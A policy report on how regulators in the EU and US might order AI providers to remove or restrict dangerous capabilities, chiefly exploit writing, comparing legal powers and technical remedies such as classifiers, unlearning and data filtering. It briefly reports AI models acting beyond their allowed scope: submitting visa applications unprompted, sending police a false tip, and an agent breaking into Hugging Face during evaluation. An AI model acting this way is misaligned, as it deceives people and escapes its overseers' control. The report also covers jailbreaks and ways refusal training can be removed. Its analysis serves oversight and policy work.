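After the Grok scandal, EU lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. Under the agreement lawmakers reached in May, the ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them from making such material. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply, so there has hardly been time for a case.

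A general image generator could probably comply by having good safeguards, even if its weights still held everything needed to draw such a picture. The ban requires only a reasonable degree of suppression, in the sense used in the exploit example. An order to remove the capability from the weights would go beyond what lawmakers chose to require, even for a use that almost nobody defends.

Lawmakers could copy this approach for exploits by banning systems made for breaking into other people's computers, along with general models that lack reasonable protection against such use. They would have a harder time defining what is forbidden, because software companies pay people to write exploits for their own products, whereas no legitimate user needs a sexual image of someone who has not agreed to it.

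### Unfair practices and the *LabMD* problem

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, so a federal regulator would have to adapt a law made for something else. The FTC's power over unfair practices is the broadest candidate. When criminals use a model to steal people's data, the victims suffer a real injury that they can do little to avoid. The FTC would also have to show that this injury outweighed the model's benefits, including its help with repairing code. After Rytr, it would probably want evidence of actual attacks too.

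Even if the FTC proved all this, a court could refuse to enforce its order, as a federal appeals court did in *LabMD v. FTC* in 2018.

LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients for cancer. Against company policy, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC concluded that the company's data security as a whole was inadequate. It ordered LabMD to set up and maintain a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

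In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, the court threw out the FTC's order. Tjoflat (2018), who wrote the opinion, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly. He objected to the remedy because it required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without naming anything it had to stop doing.

He imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce such an order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD has left out some security measure, which he calls "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so the FTC can't provide the clear and convincing proof it needs to have LabMD held in contempt. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could come back to ask for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the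 company's business.

An order to "remove the dangerous capability" would fail in the same way. The FTC's expert might get a working exploit out of the model after a week of trying. The provider's expert might reply that the model refuses ordinary requests, that the flaw was an old one, and that a skilled person could have got the same result from any coding model with a week's work. All of this could be true, and the judge could not decide whether the provider had broken the order unless it defined what counts as dangerous and how hard the testers may try.

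*LabMD* also states that a court must find that a company "had the ability to comply" with an order before punishing it for contempt. If no known method removes exploit writing without ruining the model's other skills, a provider could argue that it never had that ability. The FTC could answer that the company was always able to withdraw the model, but the order would then in effect require withdrawal.

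The opinion gives more support to orders that set a result. Tjoflat wrote that the FTC could have obtained an enforceable order by telling LabMD to "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs". Such an order specifies what must no longer be possible and leaves the method to the company. On this reasoning, a regulator would not have to know how to remove a model's ability to write exploits. But a company's technicians know how to block new programs, and anyone can check whether a computer accepts one, whereas it is much harder to remove a capability from a model or to check that it is gone.

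Alston & Bird's *LabMD* (2018) warns against reading the decision as the end of the FTC's role in data security, since the court faulted how the agency had written its order, not its authority to act. The decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any region where it does business. A large AI provider has customers in all three states, so it could probably choose this court.

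### Export controls as a legal basis

Export controls are the only US power that has taken a leading model offline. For an order against a capability, one advantage they have over consumer law is that the government does not have to accuse the provider of wrongdoing. It only has to find that something dangerous might reach the wrong people abroad.

Export controls are also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on public consultation and judicial review. A provider could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

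The department has no power under these rules to order a company to retrain a model. It could come close to that by attaching conditions to a license, such as allowing foreign users only once testers can no longer get working exploits out of the model. A provider with customers around the world might well accept. But a provider that served only Americans, and employed no foreigners who used the model, would not need a license. And if a court agreed that using a hosted model is not an export, the department would lose this leverage over hosted models until Congress changed the law.

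Export controls are a powerful legal basis but poorly suited to ordering the removal of a capability. They work best for weights that a company wants to send abroad, which everyone accepts they cover.

### State attorneys general

Every state has its own consumer-protection law, usually modeled on Section 5 of the FTC Act, and an attorney general who can enforce it. California's Unfair Competition Law is among the broadest. It lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so a violation of almost any other law can support a case.

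This approach suits sexualized images better than exploits. Making and distributing many such images is already illegal, which is why California Attorney General Rob Bonta could demand in January 2026 that xAI stop at once. For exploits, California's computer-crime law covers only someone who "knowingly" provides a means of breaking into a computer, and a provider that runs classifiers and closes suspicious accounts can argue that it was trying to prevent this. An attorney general would have a stronger case against a provider that had received repeated warnings about a jailbreak and had not fixed it.

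California's *SB 53*, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, which a developer could face if it promised to suppress exploit writing and then didn't. But SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a change to the model.

### The White House statement of October 2026

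The closest the federal government has come to demanding that companies remove a behavior is a press statement. On September 29, 2026, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

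The tone changed within two weeks. Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. It also confirmed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. On October 9 the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, declared that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately, repair any harm and "implement concrete safeguards to ensure these failures do not reoccur", and said this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

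The demand concerns behavior rather than capability, because the government wanted models to stop doing these things unprompted, not to lose the ability to fill in a form. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement left unclear how the government would enforce it or what penalty a company would face.

It also cites no law. It refers to a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers, which might bind those that signed it, depending on the terms. A president cannot create duties for private companies by announcing them. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

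A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement, because Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the task force, and the Commerce Department has already shown how quickly it can act. But the statement's force comes from the threat of other powers, each with the limits described above. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents, which suggests that it now cares more about learning of failures than punishing them.

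### Proposals for a shutdown power

Several proposals would replace this improvisation with a law written for AI. Almost all of them concern shutting a model down or pausing it.

The leading example in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop these systems and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary of homeland security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according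 to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the bill's triggers as a loss of control over the model, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes a loss of control as a risky action the developer did not intend. A model that wrote an exploit because a criminal asked for one might not meet either test, since it would be working as designed. The bill would also exclude incidents during structured testing, so it apparently would not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

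An order under the bill could stop a company from running a model, end access to it or suspend accounts. According to PRIA, a service that analyzes legislation, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need them to find out what went wrong. An emergency order would therefore take the model out of service but leave it intact, which is nearly the opposite of the FTC's deletion orders. The company could presumably retrain a copy while keeping the original as evidence.

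The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

California may move sooner. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main resulting recommendations, which were released on November 18. The state would write baseline safety standards, independent testers would examine models during training and after release, and companies would need a verified plan for shutting their models down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

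Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This limit is sensible because a company already fixing the problem usually knows better than officials which part of the system to switch off.

These are still only recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom leaves office in January and that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The new legislature first meets on December 7, 2026, so it has not yet considered a bill.

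Congress could also limit what California does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown power is not on that list and might survive, but California would lose much of the information it needs to use one. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast, though the revised text had not appeared by late November.

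A proposed California ballot measure comes closest to regulating capabilities themselves. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would review companies' notices of "AI capability expansions" and could delay the expansions in limited circumstances or issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Delaying a new capability is much easier than removing an old one, because the developer can keep offering the existing model.

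### Who should decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to Governor Newsom in October, but they disagree about the role of courts. Anthropic wants independent evaluators to report dangers to California's attorney general. Under its proposal, the state could "ask a court to block" a model if the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that the judge could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Anthropic has circulated a similar draft federal bill that gives the Commerce Department a role.

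Anthropic agrees that leading companies should be able to shut their models down quickly, but it thinks a law that covers only shutdowns could give false comfort. It prefers narrower steps, such as stopping one agent or cutting off one customer. OpenAI supports shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

Both companies have an interest in the answer. Anthropic lost its best model for more than two weeks because of a letter that no judge had reviewed, and its proposal would have required a hearing first. Under OpenAI's position, a company would still need to have a switch, but no court could keep a risky model off the market.

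If officials can shut a model down without a judge's approval, a company may win in court only after its customers have left and other businesses that rely on the model have stopped working. Officials can also misjudge technical evidence, or use the threat of a shutdown to settle other quarrels with a company. But a judge who knows nothing about the model may need days to understand the danger, and an agent that is breaking into computers can do a lot of harm in an hour.

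A reasonable compromise would let officials suspend a model for a few days and require them to justify any extension before a judge. An order to remove a capability doesn't need the emergency power, because retraining a model takes at least weeks. A hearing can therefore come first, and the suspension would protect the public in the meantime.

### Free speech

In the United States, a provider would probably also argue that an order against a capability violates the First Amendment. The order would require the provider to stop its model from producing text on one subject, and courts are usually very suspicious of rules that single out speech by its content. An order to retrain the model could look even worse to a court, because the government would be telling a company to rewrite a work that people use to find information.

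The argument has some support in cases about software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption source code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that the rules restrained speech in advance. The court later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. Opponents could still cite it against the Commerce Department, which would be using the same kind of power over the publication of weights.

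Another appeals court took a different view in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. A magazine had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. An exploit is very similar, because an engineer can read it as text but the danger comes from running it.

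It is also uncertain whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. Even if outputs are not speech, users could claim a right to receive the information, and a developer that publishes weights could claim that publishing them is speech, as Bernstein did with his source code.

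The outcome would probably depend on what the order covers. An order confined to working attack code resembles the one in *Corley* and has a fair chance of surviving. An order that made a model unable to discuss how computer viruses work would suppress ordinary teaching and journalism, and a court would be right to strike it down. Much of the chemistry and biology that worries regulators falls between the two. A court would also ask why account checks or a classifier were not enough, so both American free-speech law and European proportionality would lead regulators to try safeguards before changes to the weights.

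### Due process

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking property without due process. Normally, the government must tell the owner its reasons and let them respond before the loss, which doesn't happen when a company is shut down suddenly.

Courts have long allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue for the loss afterwards. Shutting down a model is easier to defend than destroying food in one respect, since the government can reverse a shutdown by letting the model return to service. The emergency exception would not cover an order to delete the only copy of the weights, because deletion would be irreversible, and unnecessary once the model was offline.

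Under the AI Act, the Commission normally has to give its reasons and hear the provider before it imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. The provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts. This is close to the procedure Anthropic asked for in June.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Measure available | Who decides | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Serious concern about systemic risk after an evaluation; for restriction or recall, only that it is "necessary and appropriate" | Mitigation, which could include removal; restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Threatened in September 2026; no known request |
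| EU ban on tools for sexualized images | A system made for such images, or sold without reasonable safeguards | Better safeguards, or an end to sales | The Commission and national authorities | Compliance deadline passed on December 2, 2026; no known case |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order specific enough for a court to enforce | FTC, subject to court review | Never against a model's capability; the FTC set aside its order on Rytr's review-writing feature |
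| Export controls | A risk that dangerous technology reaches foreign users | A license requirement, perhaps with conditions | Commerce Department | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| State consumer law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A court order to stop the practice | A judge, at the attorney general's request | California's demand to xAI over sexualized images; no known court order against a capability |
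| White House statement, October 2026 | An incident involving a company's model | Reporting, repair of harm and new safeguards | The White House task force, with no stated means of enforcement | Addressed to Anthropic and all other AI companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Slowdown or shutdown, with the weights preserved | Secretary of homeland security | In committee |
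| California's recommendations | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | Immediate shutdown | State officials | No bill yet |
| Anthropic's proposal to California | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm | A pause in release, internal use or further work | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Proposal only |

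## Writing the order: naming the capability and choosing the remedy

Whichever legal power a regulator uses, it must state precisely what the model must no longer be able to do and justify its choice of remedy. The *LabMD* court would not enforce an order that only told a company to be reasonable, and EU law requires the mildest measure that works.

### Naming the capability

The description has to cover the task, the level of skill, the conditions of use, and the lawful uses that the model should keep.

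An order should name a task that testers can watch a model do. "Hacking" is too broad. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides a cyberattack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a flaw and building an exploit, launching it, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. Much of this overlaps with ordinary computer work. A narrower test, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, measures whether a model can develop an exploit from start to finish when given a vulnerability. An order based on that task would still let the model find flaws, which is the part of the work that defenders need most.

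The level of skill matters because many coding models can write a simple exploit. A regulator could set a fixed level or define it relative to other models. Anthropic took the second approach with Fable 5's classifiers, which aim to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that "other widely available models cannot" identify. This avoids restricting what people can easily get elsewhere, but the permitted level rises every time a competitor releases a better model. Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on the government exploit test in July 2026, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Three months later, K3's successor was solving more than twice as many of the exploit tasks created by its developer, Moonshot, as K3 had. A fixed level is easier to enforce, and the regulator can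 revise it as models improve.

The conditions of use include how many attempts people get, what tools they have, and whether they can train the model further. A model that produces a working exploit once in fifty attempts is little help to an impatient amateur, but a criminal group could run it fifty times, because a computer can check whether each exploit works.

For the lawful uses, a regulator could start from the list that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

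- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid.
- **High-risk dual use:** developing exploits, testing a client's defenses by breaking in, and finding flaws that other models miss. Professionals do all of this legitimately, so what matters is who is asking and with whose permission.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that existing tools can already find.
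- **Benign:** fixing known flaws, debugging, analyzing malware, and teaching.

The benign class is a reasonable starting point for deciding what an order should protect. But Anthropic wrote the list to sort requests, which a classifier can do fairly well. The skills behind those requests overlap in the weights, so a remedy that changes the weights could damage skills in several classes.

### A bad clause and a better one

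A regulator in a hurry might write:

> The provider shall remove the model's dangerous hacking capabilities and take reasonable steps to prevent their return.

The provider and the regulator could disagree about what the clause requires. It does not define "dangerous" or protect code repair, and "remove" could mean anything from adding a filter to deleting the model. A judge asked to punish a violation would face the same dispute between experts that Tjoflat imagined in *LabMD*.

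A better clause might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations:

> From March 1, the provider may offer the model to the public only if independent testers, using it in any way open to the public, produce working exploits for at most 10 of the 100 vulnerabilities in a sealed test set. A working exploit makes the target program run code the testers choose while its standard protections are on. For each vulnerability, the testers receive the source code, the compiled program and a description of the flaw. They may make 20 attempts and spend up to $2,000 on computing. The model must still repair at least 90 percent of the flaws it repaired in the regulator's test before the change. The limit on exploits does not apply to customers whose identity and professional need the provider has checked under Annex A.

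A judge can check compliance with this clause by counting exploits, so it avoids most of the *LabMD* problem. It sets a result and leaves the method to the provider, as the court suggested the FTC could have done. The regulator could base the limit of ten on how many exploits the same testers produce with tools that are already publicly available.

The words "in any way open to the public" demand more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Suppressing the capability may be enough for a hosted model. But the testers could alter the weights of an open-weight model, so a filter or trained refusals would not satisfy the clause.

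Requiring the provider to keep 90 percent of the model's repair skill protects users, but there may be no method that removes the exploit skill while keeping that much. In that case, the regulator must either accept a larger loss of repair skill or let the provider limit the model to approved customers.

### When a jailbreak is serious enough to act on

A regulator also needs a threshold for starting a case. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with industry partners, could provide one. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

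- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
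- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the top score.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the final level, for instance when the provider has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

A regulator could, for example, investigate at CJS-3 and consider a suspension at CJS-4. Thresholds like these would have given the Commerce Department and Anthropic a definite standard to argue over in June, though they might not have settled the dispute. Anthropic found that much weaker models could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, the jailbreak's capability gain was close to zero, and assessors following the draft rules might have stopped there, without considering the officials' worry about what else the technique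 might unlock.

The scale measures danger relative to what is already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Measuring danger this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but as a legal threshold it would exempt a capability from regulation once enough companies had released it, even if criminals were using it every day.

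Ease of weaponization and discoverability also measure the jailbreak rather than the capability. A regulator can learn little from them about an open-weight model without effective safeguards, because anyone can use the capability without a jailbreak. A technique known only to one trustworthy researcher scores zero for discoverability until someone posts it online.

The scale is probably better for deciding when to open an investigation than for judging whether a provider has broken an order. Assessors have to make several judgment calls, and a provider facing a fine would contest each one.

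### The seven remedies

The table runs from the least drastic remedy to the most drastic. The times are rough estimates and leave out independent testing.

| Remedy | How it works | What it takes away | Time and lost usefulness | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A separate system blocks requests or answers | Most users' access to the capability | Days to weeks; it also blocks some harmless requests | Urgent problems with a hosted model |
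| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | The usual answer, but not the skill | Days to weeks; more refusals of innocent requests | A second layer behind a classifier |
| Restricted access | The provider checks who customers are before letting them use the capability | Access for everyone else | Weeks; independent researchers and small firms may lose out | Skills that many professionals need |
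| Unlearning | Further training disrupts how the model processes hazardous material | Performance on the subject, and perhaps some of the skill | Days to weeks; related subjects suffer | Narrow bodies of knowledge |
| Retraining on filtered data | The developer trains the model again without the hazardous material | What the model could learn only from that material | Weeks to months; up to the full cost of a new model | Open-weight models, before release |
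| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model | Every public use, lawful or not | Hours; users must switch to another model | Emergencies and missed deadlines |
| Destruction | The provider deletes every copy it holds | The model itself | Hours to delete, and months to replace | Weights that nobody can keep safe |

A classifier needs examples of what it has to catch. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter can block pictures of Spiderman only if its developers have trained it to recognize him. A classifier for exploits likewise needs examples of exploits. If a regulator ordered a developer to delete all its exploit code, as the FTC ordered companies to delete photos, the developer would lose the material it needs to train the classifier. An order that combines several remedies should let the developer keep such material, stored securely, for safety work.

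In refusal training, the developer pairs prohibited requests with refusals and rewards the model for refusing. The model learns to recognize such requests partly by their wording, so someone who disguises a request as routine debugging may still get an answer. Unlike a classifier, the learned refusal behavior is copied along with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train it away.

Of the milder remedies, only restricted access keeps the whole skill available to defenders. Anthropic plans to block high-risk dual-use requests to Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to "known good actors". In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested combining restricted access with unlearning. The provider would give everyday users a model that had undergone unlearning, and give the original to approved users such as security professionals and virologists. It would have to run two models and protect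 the stronger one.

### How one unlearning method works

Li and colleagues developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that later researchers have often used as a starting point. They also built the WMDP benchmark, whose 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry test knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. RMU trains the model so that these numbers become useless for hazardous text and stay the same for other text.

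The developer needs two collections of text. The "forget" texts deal with the hazardous subject, and the "retain" texts are harmless. Training then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

> total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss
>
> forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget texts
>
> retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain texts

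Here h(t) is the token's activations at one chosen layer of the model being modified, and h₀(t) is the token's activations at the same layer of an unmodified copy. The vector u is a random direction that the developer picks once and keeps, and c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving everything else.

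Suppose each token had only two activations instead of thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a passage about exploits starts at (1, 2). Its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61, and training pushes it towards (6, 8), where the forget loss is zero. A token in a harmless passage starts at (3, 1). If it drifts to (3, 2), the retain loss is 1. With α at 100, that small drift adds 100 to the total loss, so training strongly discourages it.

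RMU's target has no meaning, so later layers receive numbers that don't correspond to anything they learned to process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. RMU therefore scrambles the model's processing of a subject rather than finding and erasing stored facts. The facts may still be in the weights, so an order should not treat unlearning as removal without further tests.

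RMU takes little compute compared with training a model, because it updates only three layers. Li and colleagues tried it on three open-weight models. On one of them, Yi-34B, accuracy fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent on the biology questions and from 49.7 to 29.0 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning for chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

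The average MMLU score hides a problem for the exploit example. Tests on a smaller model showed that RMU had also removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. The researchers had collected texts on ordinary computer security that could serve as retain texts, but they found that RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because retain texts too close to the forgotten subject taught it to the model again. A regulator who wants a model to lose the ability to write exploits but keep the ability to repair vulnerabilities would need the kind of separation that RMU handled worst.

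### Unlearning research since then

Much of the later work tries to make the method more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for disturbing activations regardless of what the activations represent. Its method targets selected features to separate wanted from unwanted knowledge, even where the two overlap.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes another approach, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Developers can find the features linked to a hazardous subject and clamp them, which means holding them at a fixed value when they appear. The paper criticizes RMU because nobody can interpret the changes it makes to the weights. With clamping, a developer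 could at least give a regulator a list of the features it had targeted. But clamping happens while the model is running, so someone with the weights could presumably run the model without it.

Unlearning can also add to what a model does. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that representation misdirection, an unlearning method, can produce side behaviors and capabilities that the person applying it can control. A regulator should therefore have the whole model retested after any unlearning, not only the capability named in the order.

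Most of this evidence comes from testing fairly small models with multiple-choice questions. Answering a question about how an exploit works is very different from writing one, which can take a model hours of trial and error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning to use its knowledge. Conversely, a leading model that had lost this knowledge might work it out again from the source code it was given. None of these studies shows that a leading model can lose the ability to write exploits and remain a good programmer.

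### Training without the material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. To find these texts, they searched for telltale terms, then used a classifier to judge the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

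The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the missing subject through further training far better than models treated with existing post-training methods. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can build a capable model without particular dangerous knowledge. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other defenses.

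Filtering training data requires training a new model, and it seems better suited to removing knowledge than skill. Specialized facts about viruses appear in a limited number of documents, but a model can learn much of what it needs to write exploits from ordinary code.

Distillation takes less computing power. The developer applies unlearning to the original model, then trains a second model, the student, to imitate its outputs. Those outputs lack the removed knowledge, so the student is not exposed to the scrambled version that may remain in the original's weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In their method, the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a blank model, and the developer chooses how much damage to do. More damage makes the unlearning more robust but takes more computing power to repair.

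At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as training a new model on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. It required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. These figures come from small models learning simple language and arithmetic tasks, although the method also helped on WMDP. For a leading model, even 60 percent of the original training cost would be very expensive. If the unlearned model can still explain a flaw well enough to repair it, the student will learn that too, and may relearn how to exploit the flaw.

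### What the cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro achieved

Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is the closest real example of filtering data to reduce a model's exploit skill. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score on the company's exploit test from K3's 33.3 percent to 90.5 percent, a gain of 57.2 points. Removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

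The cut also doubled the share of tasks the models failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the models had only three attempts at each task. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machines can try as often as they like, and might make up much of the difference.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, which is probably part of the reason the cut was small. The general coding tasks that Moonshot kept may also account for most of the improvement. Maier notes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. To find out how much each cause contributed, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch without security data, and perhaps another with fewer coding tasks.

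Whether K3.1 Pro would comply with an order depends on how the clause is worded. It solved 81 percent of Moonshot's tasks, so it would fail the better clause above, which allows 10 percent on a similar test. But it might pass a relative standard, since Moonshot says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

Constantin reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score if Moonshot had not cut the security data. The cut therefore kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better tool than they could already download, although K3.1 Pro was still very capable.

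The cut seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Moonshot argues that defenders need open models too, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. But the published comparison appears to cover only exploits, so it doesn't show whether the cut made the model worse at fixing security flaws.

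Maier suggests that people could ask other developers to publish the same comparison. A regulator could require it whenever a developer proposes filtering as a remedy. Otherwise, a developer could delete a large amount of data and describe the effort at length without showing what effect the deletion had.

### Whether removing data controls what a model produces

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information from the training data does not always stop a model from producing it. If a developer deletes a phone number from the data and trains a new model, the model may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also infer one person's health from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. Models are useful because they go beyond their training data, and developers cannot switch this off for one subject. K3.1 Pro,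 for example, kept writing exploits without the security data.

They add that controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them. A user may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule and need help with only one step. The answer could be a harmless fact about a single chemical reaction, which no filter would have reason to block. Similarly, an attacker working on an exploit may only need to know what one function does.

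Defenders of unlearning can answer some of these objections. A developer does not need a complete list of hazardous texts, because RMU worked from a sample and the models then did badly on questions that were not used in the training. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that unlearning also affected the more dangerous knowledge for which the public questions are a proxy.

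They also argue that unlearning offers protection that a filter cannot, because a user who gets past an unlearned model's safeguards can reach less of the dangerous capability. They proposed it only as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution".

Bogen and colleagues have the stronger argument about guarantees, since no developer can promise that a general-purpose model will never help with an exploit. But a regulator doesn't need that promise. A remedy that makes attacks much harder for most people may be worth ordering even if a determined expert can get around it.

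Their advice on the legal standard is harder to apply. They expect judges and regulators to accept a developer's reasonable best efforts and to look at the steps it took instead of demanding perfect results. That is fair to developers, but the FTC's order against LabMD failed because it relied on the word "reasonable". A regulator could instead set a measurable limit wherever a good test exists. Where none does, it could list specific steps, such as filtering named data sources and publishing a comparison like Moonshot's.

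### Withdrawal and destruction

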